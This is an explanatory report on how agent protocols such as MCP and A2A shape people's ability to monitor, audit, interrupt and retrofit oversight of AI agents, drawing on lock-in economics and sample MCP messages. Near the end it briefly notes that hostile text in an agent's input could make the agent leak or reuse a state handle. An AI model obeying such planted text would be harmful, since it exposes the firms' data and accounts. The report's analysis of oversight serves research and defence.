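# How interoperability standards for AI agents could lock in or erode oversight capacity

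## Agent protocols, oversight and lock-in explained

An agent protocol is a shared set of message formats and rules that AI agents use to communicate with tools or other agents. The two best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which links agents to one another. Neither existed before November 2024, and thousands of programs now depend on them. Their designers had to decide what a message must record, how a program shows who runs it, and whether anyone can stop a task after it starts. These technical choices limit how well people can follow what agents do and step in when something goes wrong. They become harder to change as more firms build on a protocol, whether they help oversight or hurt it.

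### Agents and tool calls

*A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent broadly, as autonomous software that perceives its surroundings through inputs and acts on them through outputs to reach set goals. MCP and A2A concern a narrower group of agents, AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools or other agents. Most of them run on a large language model, which by itself only produces text.

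A tool call lets a model act through the text it writes. Ehtesham and colleagues describe "function calling", the form of tool call that OpenAI introduced in 2023. A developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. At any step, the model can then write a short structured message instead of ordinary prose, naming a function and filling in its arguments. Software outside the model reads the message, runs the function and returns the result, and the model continues from there.

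The model never operates the tool directly. It sends a request as a message that another program can record, inspect or refuse, which makes the protocol a natural place for oversight. This oversight is limited, however, because the message shows only what the agent asked for, not what the tool then did.

### What MCP and A2A do

Before common protocols, developers connected each agent to each tool separately, so ten agents and twenty tools could need 200 connectors. With a common protocol, each agent and tool implements the rules once, for a total of thirty implementations. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the post that launched MCP, Anthropic complained that every new data source needed its own custom connection.

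MCP divides the work among three kinds of program. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host application, such as a chat program, coordinates the model and opens a separate client for each server. The server offers tools, and the client is the agent's side of the connection. The full conversation stays with the host, and servers should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. This protects users, since a weather tool does not need to read someone's email, but it also means that a server's operator knows little about why a call was made.

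A2A connects agents to other agents. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a client agent that formulates a task and a remote agent that carries it out. The remote agent advertises its abilities in an Agent Card, a structured file that other agents can read. A task may finish at once or run for days, and its output is called an "artifact". An agent making an MCP call names the exact operation it wants, whereas an A2A task gives the remote agent a goal and lets it choose the steps. Those steps can stay private. A2A Protocol's *What is A2A?* lists "opaque execution" as a design principle, meaning that agents can cooperate without exposing their internal logic, memory or tools. The stated reasons are intellectual property and security.

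The main dates are few:

- November 2024: Anthropic releases MCP.
- April 2025: Google releases A2A, with more than 50 partner companies. In June it hands the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, as Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc (2025), in *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, announced.
- December 2025: The Linux Foundation forms the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and Anthropic donates MCP to it.
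- March 2026: A2A reaches version 1.0, its first stable specification.
- 28 July 2026: MCP's maintainers publish a major revision, which among other things makes every request self-contained.
- August 2026: A2A moves to the AAIF, so that one body now hosts both protocols.

### How a protocol becomes a standard

A protocol is a set of rules that programs can follow. It becomes a standard when many parties treat it as the one to follow. Sometimes a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), formally approves it, but this is not necessary. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, point out that informal proposals often become standards in practice once enough users and developers adopt them.

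Formal approval does not ensure that a standard will be widely used. In 2000 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents ratified a language for messages between software agents, with precise definitions of what it meant to request, agree or refuse. Ehtesham and colleagues report that its complexity confined it largely to academic and defence projects. In the 1980s ISO and its partners developed a family of network standards called OSI, endorsed by the European Community and by vendors including IBM. The rival TCP/IP protocols had less official support but more users. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s many of the committees drafting OSI were coordinating their work by email that ran over TCP/IP.

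MCP became a standard the way TCP/IP did, through adoption that no law required, but much faster. OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, began supporting it across its products in March 2025. By that December, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among MCP's adopters and counted more than 10,000 published servers. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential servers by February 2026, and note that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits that developers use to build on MCP. Adoption by rivals is better evidence than downloads, which are a poor measure of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

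The case for lock-in is weaker for A2A. More than 150 organisations back it, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), and the large cloud providers have built in support. Yet Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found only 5 of 22 AI firms using it. A protocol becomes hard to leave only when companies run their business on it, which is a larger commitment than backing it.

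### A booking across three firms

Suppose an employee of firm A asks the firm's AI purchasing agent to arrange a two-day trip to a trade fair for under €900. The purchasing agent reads the Agent Card of an AI travel agent that firm B operates, and sends it a task over A2A. B's agent picks a flight and a hotel, then uses MCP to call a payment tool that firm C runs. C charges A's account, B's agent returns an itinerary, and A's agent passes it to the employee.

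The itinerary turns out to have the wrong month on it, and the charge is €2,900.

By default, each firm holds a different piece of the story. A has the task it sent and the itinerary it got back. C has a payment request from a program at B. Only B has both ends, and B may be the firm at fault. Whoever is responsible for agents at A would want to know:

- what A's agent actually asked for, and on which employee's authority
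- whether B's agent altered the dates or the budget, or passed part of the job to yet another agent
- whether any person at any of the three firms approved the charge
- whether A can still cancel, and whether cancelling with B also reverses the payment at C
- which other bookings now under way contain the same error

A public investigator, say from a consumer protection agency, has no account with any of the firms and must first learn which company operated each agent and tool, and which model and software version each was running that day. The records of A, B and C need a shared identifier, or nobody can match the payment to the request that led to it. The investigator also needs some assurance that no one edited the records afterwards, and would ask how many customers of other firms the same fault has reached, which A has little reason to ask.

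### Oversight capacity

Four abilities make up oversight capacity: to monitor agents, to audit what they did, to interrupt them, and to retrofit new safeguards later.

Monitoring means watching agents while they work. Firm A could send its agents' messages through a gateway, a program between agents and tools that can log, block or route messages. Two of the ten entries in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* are such gateways. The gateway might alert a manager whenever an agent asks to spend more than €1,000. It would not have sent an alert about the booking, because the only message that left Firm A asked for a trip under €900.

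Auditing means reconstructing events afterwards, which requires a trace, a set of linked records showing which request caused which later ones. The Model Context Protocol changelog (2026) documents a convention for carrying trace identifiers inside a request. The investigator could line up the records of A, B and C if all three passed along the same identifier, but if B dropped it, the investigator could not use it to follow requests past B.

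Interrupting an agent means stopping or pausing it in the middle of a task. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes an operation called Cancel Task, which A's agent could send to B's if it noticed the wrong month, though the message might not arrive before C has taken the money.

A retrofit is a safeguard added to a protocol after it is in wide use. An early example comes from MCP, whose first release had no standard way to check whether a client had permission to use a restricted server. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the maintainers added one in March 2025, four months after launch, and made it optional. They based it on OAuth, a common way for a user to let one program act on their behalf in another without sharing a password. The ability to retrofit is the fourth oversight ability, and it determines whether overseers can repair the other three (monitoring, audit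 and interruption) when they prove inadequate.

A written commitment to oversight also does not create the capacity for it. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires that users explicitly consent to all data access and operations, and keep control over what actions are taken. Bucknall and colleagues observe that such language leaves the responsibility with the developers who build on MCP and with the users themselves. People at firm A will see an approval screen only if a developer builds one, and the protocol can make that job easy or awkward.

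### Lock-in and what it could do to oversight

Lock-in is a state in which users stay with a standard because switching on their own would hurt them too much, even if another standard would serve them or others better. A switch that would ruin one firm might do little harm if all firms made it together. Lock-in can also affect people who don't choose the protocol, such as the investigator in the booking example, who would gain from better records.

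A standard has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it. Firm B supports A2A because its customers' agents do, and each firm that adopts it gives the next one more reason to do the same. The installed base is the set of systems already running a given standard or version. When MCP's maintainers publish a revision, servers in the installed base don't change until someone updates them.

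Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. If MCP's first release had required every client to prove its identity, developers would have written their servers to expect that proof. Path dependence does not always lead to lock-in, because users who arrived at a standard through a series of accidents may still be able to switch away from it easily.

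A common protocol can make it easier for a company to switch providers but harder to leave the protocol itself. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes the hope that shared protocols will let companies pick AI providers by cost or performance. Firm A could replace firm B with another travel agent without changing its own software. Leaving A2A would be harder, because A would have to find travel firms willing to leave with it. It is uncertain whether agent protocols are already this hard to leave. Bucknall and colleagues think MCP may be, given the tens of thousands of servers in use, but they do not claim to have shown that it already has a security deficit.

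Shared standards and lock-in can help oversight. With a shared format, a monitor has one kind of message to read instead of hundreds, and Bucknall and colleagues note that standardised interactions offer an opportunity for attribution and oversight. If firm C's payment tool and every tool like it refused calls that lacked a trace identifier, B could not quietly stop supplying one. Lock-in would then keep a good practice in place even if some firms preferred to drop it.

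Wide adoption of a protocol can also lock in a gap in oversight. If thousands of servers keep no record of who called them, a firm that requires such records will find few tools it can use, and each server's operator will have little reason to change first.

A standard can also remove information that overseers used to have. Without A2A, firm A's agent might have searched for flights and called the payment tool itself, and A's log would have shown every step, including a charge of €2,900. Once A can easily delegate the whole trip to B, those steps move to B's systems, and A's log shows only the task it sent and the itinerary it received. A can still ask for more detail under A2A, and B could agree to supply it, but the protocol makes it easy and normal to delegate without that detail.

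The questions are whether MCP and A2A are now likely to lock in or erode the capacity for each of monitoring, audit, interruption and retrofit, and how long it will remain practical to change that outcome.

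## Why a widely used standard is hard to change

Economists began to model lock-in in the 1980s, using examples such as typewriters, railways and cars. In their models, people who each choose sensibly can end up stuck with a standard when they would all prefer a different one. Agent protocols raise a further problem that keyboards do not, because the firms that choose a protocol have little reason to consider the value of better records to outsiders, such as the investigator in the booking example.

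### Typists and typewriters

Most English-language keyboards have the letters QWERTY at the top left. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces this layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that struck the paper tended to jam when a typist worked fast, so Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jamming. Remington, an arms maker, began manufacturing the machine in 1873. It sold poorly at first, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000. Competitors soon offered typewriters without the bars that jammed. Some of these had a layout called "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that could spell more than 70 percent of English words.

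Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY too, although better engineering had removed the original reason for the layout. David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the beginning. It created three conditions that together produced lock-in. First, typewriters and typists' skills were useful only when their layouts matched, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Second, there were economies of scale, since each new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and each machine sold made the layout more worth learning. Third, a typist who had memorised one layout was expensive to retrain, so the investment was nearly irreversible.

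Switching costs were also uneven. Manufacturers could change the keys on their machines cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. MCP may have a similar imbalance. A few large host applications connect to tens of thousands of servers, and many of those servers may have no regular maintainer. The hosts would then have to keep supporting whatever the servers still use, even if the hosts' developers could switch in a week. Rewriting software is easier than retraining typists, though, so David's third condition probably applies less strongly to protocols than it did to keyboards.

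### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur worked out the mathematics of this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The paper starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and people may drive on either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else chooses it too, and nobody can predict beforehand which side it will be.

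*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) made Arthur's formal model widely known. The model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of adopter. R-types naturally prefer A, and S-types prefer B. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks the technology worth more to them at that moment. Each technology's worth rises with the number of people who have already chosen it.

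Suppose that, before anyone has adopted either technology, A is worth a to an R-type and B is worth b. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds r to its value, so the R-type gets a + r·n from A, which has n earlier adopters, and b + r·m from B, which has m. The R-type chooses B once its lead, m − n, exceeds (a − b)/r, which is the strength of the person's preference for A divided by the value of one extra adopter. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, gives the matching calculation for S-types, who choose A once its lead is large enough.

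In an invented example, R-types value A at 20 and B at 11 before anyone has adopted either, S-types value A at 11 and B at 20, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 2 to its value. The critical lead is then 9/2, or 4.5. The next S-type still chooses B if A is four adopters ahead, but chooses A if it is five ahead. That choice increases A's lead to six, and every later adopter of either type also chooses A.

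Until that happens, each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. From a level start, A and B each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and it takes 25 adopters on average for one of them to win. If A starts two adopters ahead, its chance rises to 70 percent. The winner may not be the better technology for a large number of users, because the people who decide the contest choose while both technologies still have few users.

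Arthur argues that once the leading technology is too far ahead, a small subsidy to the losing one achieves nothing, while a large subsidy can swing the whole market and drive out the former winner. Intervention is most useful before the lead becomes decisive, but that is also when people know least about which technology deserves help.

The model leaves out several things that matter for software. In the model, adopters choose once and never switch, they ignore what later adopters will do, and nobody owns either technology. But a firm that runs agents can upgrade or support two protocols at once. Arthur also notes that rivals can share a market if the advantages of wide adoption eventually level off. An early lead for MCP therefore doesn't prove lock-in, but it is a reason to look for it.

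Arthur thinks the most common real case is simpler than any of this. People adopt a technology because it suits their needs, but by the time those needs change, too much other equipment depends on it for them to switch. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. Oversight could easily follow this pattern. A protocol that suited developers who wanted to connect a chat program to their files may be poorly suited to overseeing agents that spend money across several firms.

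### Expectations and the installed base

Adopters do look ahead, and Katz and Shapiro (1985) modeled the effect of their expectations in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. In the model, a buyer values a product at r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth to that buyer without a network and v(y) is the value added by a network that the buyer expects to reach size y. The buyer chooses the brand whose value exceeds its price by the most. Katz and Shapiro found that there can be several outcomes in which buyers' expectations prove correct. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. With different expectations, firms with the same products and costs could have shared the market.

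They also distinguish direct network effects from indirect ones. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, which is a direct effect. A2A works in much the same way because its users want to reach one another's agents. A computer becomes more useful when many people own the same kind because programmers then write more software for it, which is an indirect effect. MCP has this indirect effect because more clients attract more servers, and vice versa.

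Katz and Shapiro's other main result is that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even where it would benefit society, because it lets smaller rivals share the advantage of the larger firms' size. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even where it would leave society worse off. Anthropic, by contrast, let its rivals use MCP and then gave the protocol to a foundation.

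In *The Art of Standards Wars* (1999), a guide for managers, and their book *Information Rules*, Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian write that a company that opens its technology to everyone improves the odds of wide adoption but gives up some control and profit. They also distinguish new technologies that work with products already in use from those that don't. Backward compatibility makes a new version easier to adopt but limits how much it can improve.

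Compatibility has already limited a security fix in MCP. The protocol's optional permission check of March 2025 relied on Dynamic Client Registration, a procedure by which a client registers with a server it has not connected to before. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of servers with permission checks, in which 96.6 percent of those tested had a flaw in this procedure. Some of the flaws let attackers intercept authorisation codes. The November 2025 specification moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing programs would still work.

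A gradual changeover creates a further problem, which Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call "excess inertia". The first users of a new standard can connect to hardly anyone, so they bear most of the burden of a transition that will benefit later users. People may wait for one another and never switch, even though they would be better off if they all did. Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite mistake, "excess momentum", in which people switch too readily because they have no reason to count the loss to users left stranded on the old standard. With agents, a fashionable new protocol with poor record-keeping could draw firms away from an established one with good record-keeping, and leave the remaining users with fewer partners.

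### A worked example

Suppose many firms operate agents, and each must choose between the old version of a protocol and a new one. Let s be the share of other operators who use the new version. The old version is worth 10 − 8s to an operator, and the new one is worth 4 + 8s. The units are arbitrary and could be thousands of euros a month.

In these formulas, the new version is better in itself. Without any partners, it would be worth 4 and the old one 2. The rest of the value, up to 8, comes from being able to connect to other operators.

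Each operator earns 10 when everyone uses the old version and would earn 12 if everyone moved to the new one, but an operator who moves alone earns only 4. If s is the share of operators who have moved, an operator earns 10 − 8s with the old version and 4 + 8s with the new one. These are equal at s = 0.375, which economists call the tipping point. Below that share, no operator wants to move, although all would gain from moving together. Above it, every operator still using the old version wants to move, and each move makes the new version more attractive to the rest.

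Everyone in this example is sensible and well informed, and they agree on which version is better. They only lack a way to switch together, and there are several cheap ways to provide one. The maintainers could set a common date for the changeover. A large customer could persuade 40 percent of operators to commit in advance, each on the condition that the others do too. Someone could also compensate the early movers for their losses. The first would need 6, and the payments would fall to zero as the share that had switched approached 37.5 percent, for an average of 3 per operator paid. After that, the remaining operators would switch without being paid.

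If the new version carries audit duties, each operator who uses it must keep detailed records and supply them on request, which costs that operator 3. Each operator's records are worth 5 in total to outsiders, who don't choose the protocol. These outsiders might be defrauded customers, public investigators, or other firms that can avoid a fault once someone has traced its cause.

| Share of others on the new version | Old version | New version, no audit duties | New version with audit duties |
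|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 37.5% | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 50% | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 56.25% | 5.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 12 | 9 |

With the audit duties, the new version is worth 1 + 8s to an operator, where s is the share of operators that have adopted it, and the tipping point rises to 56.25 percent. Payments to early movers would have to start at 9 and continue until adoption reached that point, and they would cost 2.25 times as much in total as they would without the duties. If half of all operators had adopted the new version, the rest would follow if there were no audit duties, but with the duties the adopters would switch back.

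A common date would no longer solve the problem either. If all the operators met and voted, they would keep the old version, because it gives them 10 each and the audited one gives them 9. That vote would be reasonable for the operators but bad for everyone taken together. Counting outsiders, the audited version is worth 14 per operator, compared with 10 for the old version and 12 for a new version without records.

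Once the audited version is established, however, operators have a reason to keep it. An operator who returned to the old version alone would have nobody to connect to and would earn 2 instead of 9. This is the same network effect that previously kept the audited version from spreading. Which standard lasts therefore depends on where the market starts. With the same firms and costs, the market returns to the old version if the audited version's initial share is 50 percent, but reaches universal audit if that share is 60 percent.

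Lock-in preserves only those audit duties that other programs check before they agree to connect. An operator who drops the duties alone loses out only because doing so also means leaving the network. If operators could stay on the new version without keeping the records, each one who did so would save 3 and earn 12, and soon nobody would keep them. Firm B has to send a trace identifier if firm C's payment tool refuses any call without one, but network effects give B no reason to send it if the specification merely requires it. Even with C's check in place, B could send an identifier that matches nothing in its own records.

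The operators could also go back to the old version together. Each would gain 1, so an industry body that is good at arranging joint moves could arrange this one as well.

### Two obstacles to better oversight

Failure to coordinate and benefits that fall on outsiders call for different remedies. To solve a coordination failure, each operator must be confident that the others will move. A deadline, a change in the default settings of common software, or temporary help for the first movers can provide that confidence. When the benefits fall on outsiders, operators need a reason to take them into account. A law can require the records, courts can hold firms liable for not having them, or the people who benefit can pay. In the example, outsiders gain 5 from each operator and would need to contribute only a little more than 1 to make a joint move worthwhile for the operators. But outsiders are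 scattered, and most do not know in advance that they will need the records.

Many oversight features face both obstacles. A trace identifier is useful only if every firm in the chain passes it on, which is a coordination problem. Passing it on is also against B's interest, because it helps investigators find out whether B was at fault. If all the travel firms agreed on a format, they would solve the coordination problem, but B would still be reluctant to pass the identifier on.

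The mixture varies by feature, however. Firm A wants to be able to cancel a booking and would pay B a little more for a reliable way to do it, so competition might supply that feature once there is a common format. A's own approval screens and logs mostly benefit A, so they need little outside pressure. At the other extreme, no single customer has much reason to ask for records that let a public agency compare faults across hundreds of unrelated firms.

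In the example, a requirement would work if it bound a little over 56 percent of operators, because the rest would follow in order to connect with them. This assumes that operators deal evenly with one another, which real firms do not. For a bank whose partners all use the audited version, s is effectively 1, regardless of what travel agents use. Groups of firms that deal mainly among themselves could tip separately, so a demanding standard might survive in finance even if it failed elsewhere.

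### What adapters change

An adapter is a program that translates between two protocols or two versions of one. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) groups such converters with "multi-homing", which means supporting several standards at once, as one of four ways to make products work together. The other three are uncoordinated adoption, negotiation in a standards organisation, and following a leader.

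In theory, an adapter that links operators on different versions weakens lock-in, because an early mover can still connect to everyone else. If the adapter preserves half the benefit of a direct connection, the first mover in the example without audit duties earns 8 instead of 4, and the tipping point falls from 37.5 to 25 percent. If it preserves more than three quarters, the new version spreads from a single user without coordination.

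With audit duties, the same adapter makes the switch harder. It raises the tipping point from 56.25 to 62.5 percent, because operators who stay on the old version can still reach the audited majority. If translation preserves more than seven eighths of the benefit, an audited standard cannot last even after everyone has adopted it, because an operator who left would avoid the cost of the records and keep nearly all the connections. Adapters help operators reach the version they prefer, which is good for oversight only if their interests agree with the outsiders' interests.

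Adapters can also lose information. When an adapter converts an audited message into an older format, that format may have no field for the name of the person who authorised the request. The message still arrives, but it can be traced back only as far as the adapter unless the adapter keeps its own log. An overseer could require adapters to keep such logs, or could deliberately give up some compatibility by having audited systems refuse translated messages that lack the necessary records.

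*Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017), a paper on how standards break apart, says that firms' sunk costs can make it hard to restore compatibility later through adapters or a coordinated switch. It adds that incompatible standards are not always harmful, since users may prefer them to a single standard that one company owns.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in, but it may not be one. David reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found the rival Dvorak layout to be so much faster that it repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards. They found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior and concluded that it is about as good as any alternative. Galbraith and Kay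 (2025) continue this line of work in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, and say that David's article left many readers with lasting misconceptions about the keyboard.

A laboratory experiment also counted against the theory that markets get stuck with inferior products. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for this in a 2009 experiment and found no market that stayed with an inferior product over time. They concluded that the danger is largely theoretical.

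Liebowitz and Margolis's more general argument is about what lock-in has to mean before it counts as a failure. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- First-degree: early choices affect later ones, but the outcome is as good as any other. Driving on the right is an example if neither side of the road is better.
- Second-degree: the outcome proves to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they made the choice.
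- Third-degree: people knew, or could have known, of a better outcome that they had a feasible way to reach, and they did not reach it.

Only the third degree is an avoidable error, and they think it is rare. MCP's first release had no permission check. If its designers could not have foreseen the need for one, the omission was second-degree at worst. Methods for granting permission were already in common use elsewhere, which suggests that a better choice was available. But a simpler first release may also have attracted more users, and permission checks protect people only if the protocol is used.

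Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute one of Arthur's numerical examples, in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, although B becomes better when many people use it. Arthur's adopters all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that adopters who knew these figures and expected a large market would choose B from the start. If adopters did not know, somebody who did could profit by telling them, or by owning B and paying the first users to take it. They calculate that with 100 eventual adopters, the owner of B could afford to spend up to 2,090 to attract users, and the owner of A only 1,450.

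Early discounts from a standard's owner work well against a pure coordination failure, but poorly where the benefit goes to outsiders. The owner recovers the cost of the discounts from later users. In the worked example, the owner of the new version without audit duties could do this, since that version ends up worth 12 to each user. The owner of the audited version would have to recover the cost from operators who are worse off than before, while the people who gained are not customers. MCP and A2A are also open protocols hosted by a foundation, so no owner can charge for their use. A company that sells agents or cloud services may still gain enough from a better protocol to promote it, but its profits would depend on what its own customers value.

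Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl published a defence of David in 2009, which Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, found interesting but unsuccessful. Langlois thinks it misreads what Liebowitz and Margolis mean by an error that people could have remedied. A web page, *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, makes the more basic argument that unless the gain from a new technology exceeds the cost of switching to it without others, keeping the old one can be each person's best response to what the others do, even when a different outcome would leave everyone better off. The operators in the example are in this position at s = 0, and the argument does not depend on any fact about keyboards.

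Liebowitz and Margolis's test also has a weakness. They treat the cost of arranging a joint move like any other cost, so if it is too high, they conclude that switching is not worthwhile and that nothing has gone wrong. Almost any lasting lock-in will pass this test, since somebody would otherwise have ended it. But the cost of a joint move depends partly on institutions. A changeover that thousands of strangers could never negotiate can be easy to arrange if a body already brings the main firms together, or if most developers use the same software kit.

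The QWERTY dispute is therefore weak evidence either way about whether markets lock in bad standards. A keyboard mostly affects the person who types on it, who has good reason to want a better one. The internet is a closer comparison to AI agents, because its users also needed others to adopt the same safeguards. Those safeguards were slow to spread. Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still did not encrypt their traffic by default in 2017, about seventeen years after a standard for doing so was in place.

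## What a monitor can see in a tool call

Lock-in would preserve whatever an overseer can now see in MCP's messages, and a single tool call shows most of it. Suppose firm A's purchasing agent plans part of the trip itself instead of delegating it all to firm B. An employee has asked for a flight to a trade fair in Munich on 9 March 2027. The agent calls a flight-search tool on a server run by a fourth company, firm D, but mistakenly searches for 9 April.

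Someone could record this call in three places: A's host application, A's gateway and D's server.

### The search under the 2025 version

MCP messages to a remote server travel over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. An HTTP request has headers, which are short labelled lines at the top, followed by a body with the main content. Under the MCP version of 25 November 2025, A's client first had to introduce itself in a handshake. In shortened form:

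```
POST /mcp

{"id": 1, "method": "initialize",
 "params": {"protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
            "clientInfo": {"name": "firm-a-purchasing"}}}
```

D's server answered with its own details and could add a session identifier, which A's client then had to repeat in every later request. The handshake was compulsory, but the session identifier was D's choice, as Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, points out. The client next fetched the list of D's tools and their descriptions for the model to choose from, then sent the call:

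```
POST /mcp
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
Mcp-Session-Id: 1868a90c

{"id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_flights",
            "arguments": {"to": "MUC", "date": "2027-04-09"}}}
```

A could record everything on its own side, including the employee's request, the tool descriptions, any text the model wrote before the call, the call itself and D's reply, which together are enough to spot the mistake. The gateway could record the call and the reply but not the employee's request, and it had to open and interpret the body just to identify which tool the agent was calling. D could record the client's name, the session identifier, the tool, the arguments and whatever its own software did next, but a search for April looked normal in D's records.

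Monitors also had to sort through a lot of traffic. At Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, one tool call could generate more than 100 protocol messages, according to *Stateless*, the Agentic AI Foundation's account of a talk by two MCP maintainers.

### The same search under the July 2026 version

The version of 28 July 2026 has no handshake, so A's client can send the call straight away. The new format, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), puts more information into each request:

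```
POST /mcp
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_flights

{"id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_flights",
            "arguments": {"to": "MUC", "date": "2027-04-09"},
            "_meta": {"protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
                      "clientCapabilities": {},
                      "clientInfo": {"name": "firm-a-purchasing"},
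                      "traceparent": "00-0af7...319c-00f0...02b7-01"}}}
```

The first three names under `_meta` have a longer prefix in real messages. D's server might reply:

```
{"id": 1, "result": {"resultType": "complete",
  "structuredContent": {"search_id": "srch_8Qx2",
                        "flights": [{"flight": 1, "price_eur": 310}]}}}
```

A can still record the whole exchange, and it can now use the trace field and the `search_id` in its log to connect this call to others. The gateway can read the tool's name from a header. D receives the protocol version and the client's capabilities with every request, so its records of one call make sense without records of an earlier handshake.

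| Change in July 2026 | What overseers gain | What they lose or still lack |
|---|---|---|
| No handshake or session identifier | They can interpret each request by itself | A ready-made, if unreliable, way to group calls |
| Method and tool name in headers | A gateway can count or block calls cheaply | Most arguments stay in the body, and local tools have no headers |
| Fixed names for trace fields | Separate programs can link their records | Nobody has to send the fields |
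| State passed as handles | The agent's log shows which calls belong together | Anyone who reads the log may be able to use a carelessly designed handle |
| Servers may question users only during a client request | Each question belongs to a known call | No proof that a person answered |
| Tool lists no longer vary by connection, and clients may reuse them | One check shows what all clients with the same permissions receive | A gateway sees fewer requests for the list |
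| MCP's own Logging feature deprecated | Firms can use the recording tools they already have | MCP will have no channel of its own for a server's log messages |

### Who made the call

Under the specification, a server must reject any request that lacks the protocol version or the client's capabilities, but including the client's name is only recommended (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026). This is weaker than the release announcement, in which Model Context Protocol (2026) described each request as carrying the client's identity. Clients also choose their own names, and the protocol does not verify them, so any program could call itself "firm-a-purchasing".

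An access token is better evidence because D can match it to an account. If D uses MCP's optional permission check, A's client must attach a token to each request.

Even a valid token may not identify the employee. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026), a guide for firms moving to the new version, warns against using one broad credential for every tool call. If all of A's agents share a token, D knows that A is responsible but not which agent made the search or for whom, so A has to keep that information itself.

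### Connecting one call to the next

Session identifiers once gave D a simple way to group calls. Nwodo and Garg describe them as the backbone of any audit trail. Hugging Face first ran its servers without sessions and could not tell which clients were making which calls, so it began using session identifiers.

The identifiers were less useful than this suggests. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed them, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one session from launch until the user quit. In the first case, the identifier could not link two calls in the same conversation, and in the second, it grouped unrelated conversations together. D could not tell which kind of session an identifier referred to.

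Alexander also reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers, in which 90 percent did not use the session identifier in their own code. Only 2.5 percent used it to store application data, and 0.7 percent to route traffic. The survey probably understates how often the identifier is used for monitoring, because a company can record it in a gateway or logging system without mentioning it in the server's code. Still, sessions were a poor basis for audit, and overseers lose less from their removal than it first appears.

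Servers that need to remember something between calls can now use handles. The `search_id` in D's reply is one. If the agent wants to hold a fare, it passes the same value to D's next tool:

```
"name": "hold_fare",
"arguments": {"search_id": "srch_8Qx2", "flight": 1}
```

The handle is visible to the model, which must include it in later calls, so it appears in the conversation that A stores. An auditor at A can therefore match the hold to the search without help from D. But the protocol does not mark handles, so a gateway treats `srch_8Qx2` as ordinary text, and automatic matching requires some knowledge of D's tools.

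A handle in a log may also be a security risk. Körbächer (2026) warns in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* that hostile text in the model's input could make the agent reveal or reuse a handle. D can prevent this by checking on each call that the sender's account is allowed to use the handle. If D's server has no accounts, anyone with the handle can use it, so Alexander recommends handles that are long, random and short-lived. The old session identifiers had a similar weakness. Alexander notes that the official Python kit accepted them without checking whether they belonged to the account that sent them.

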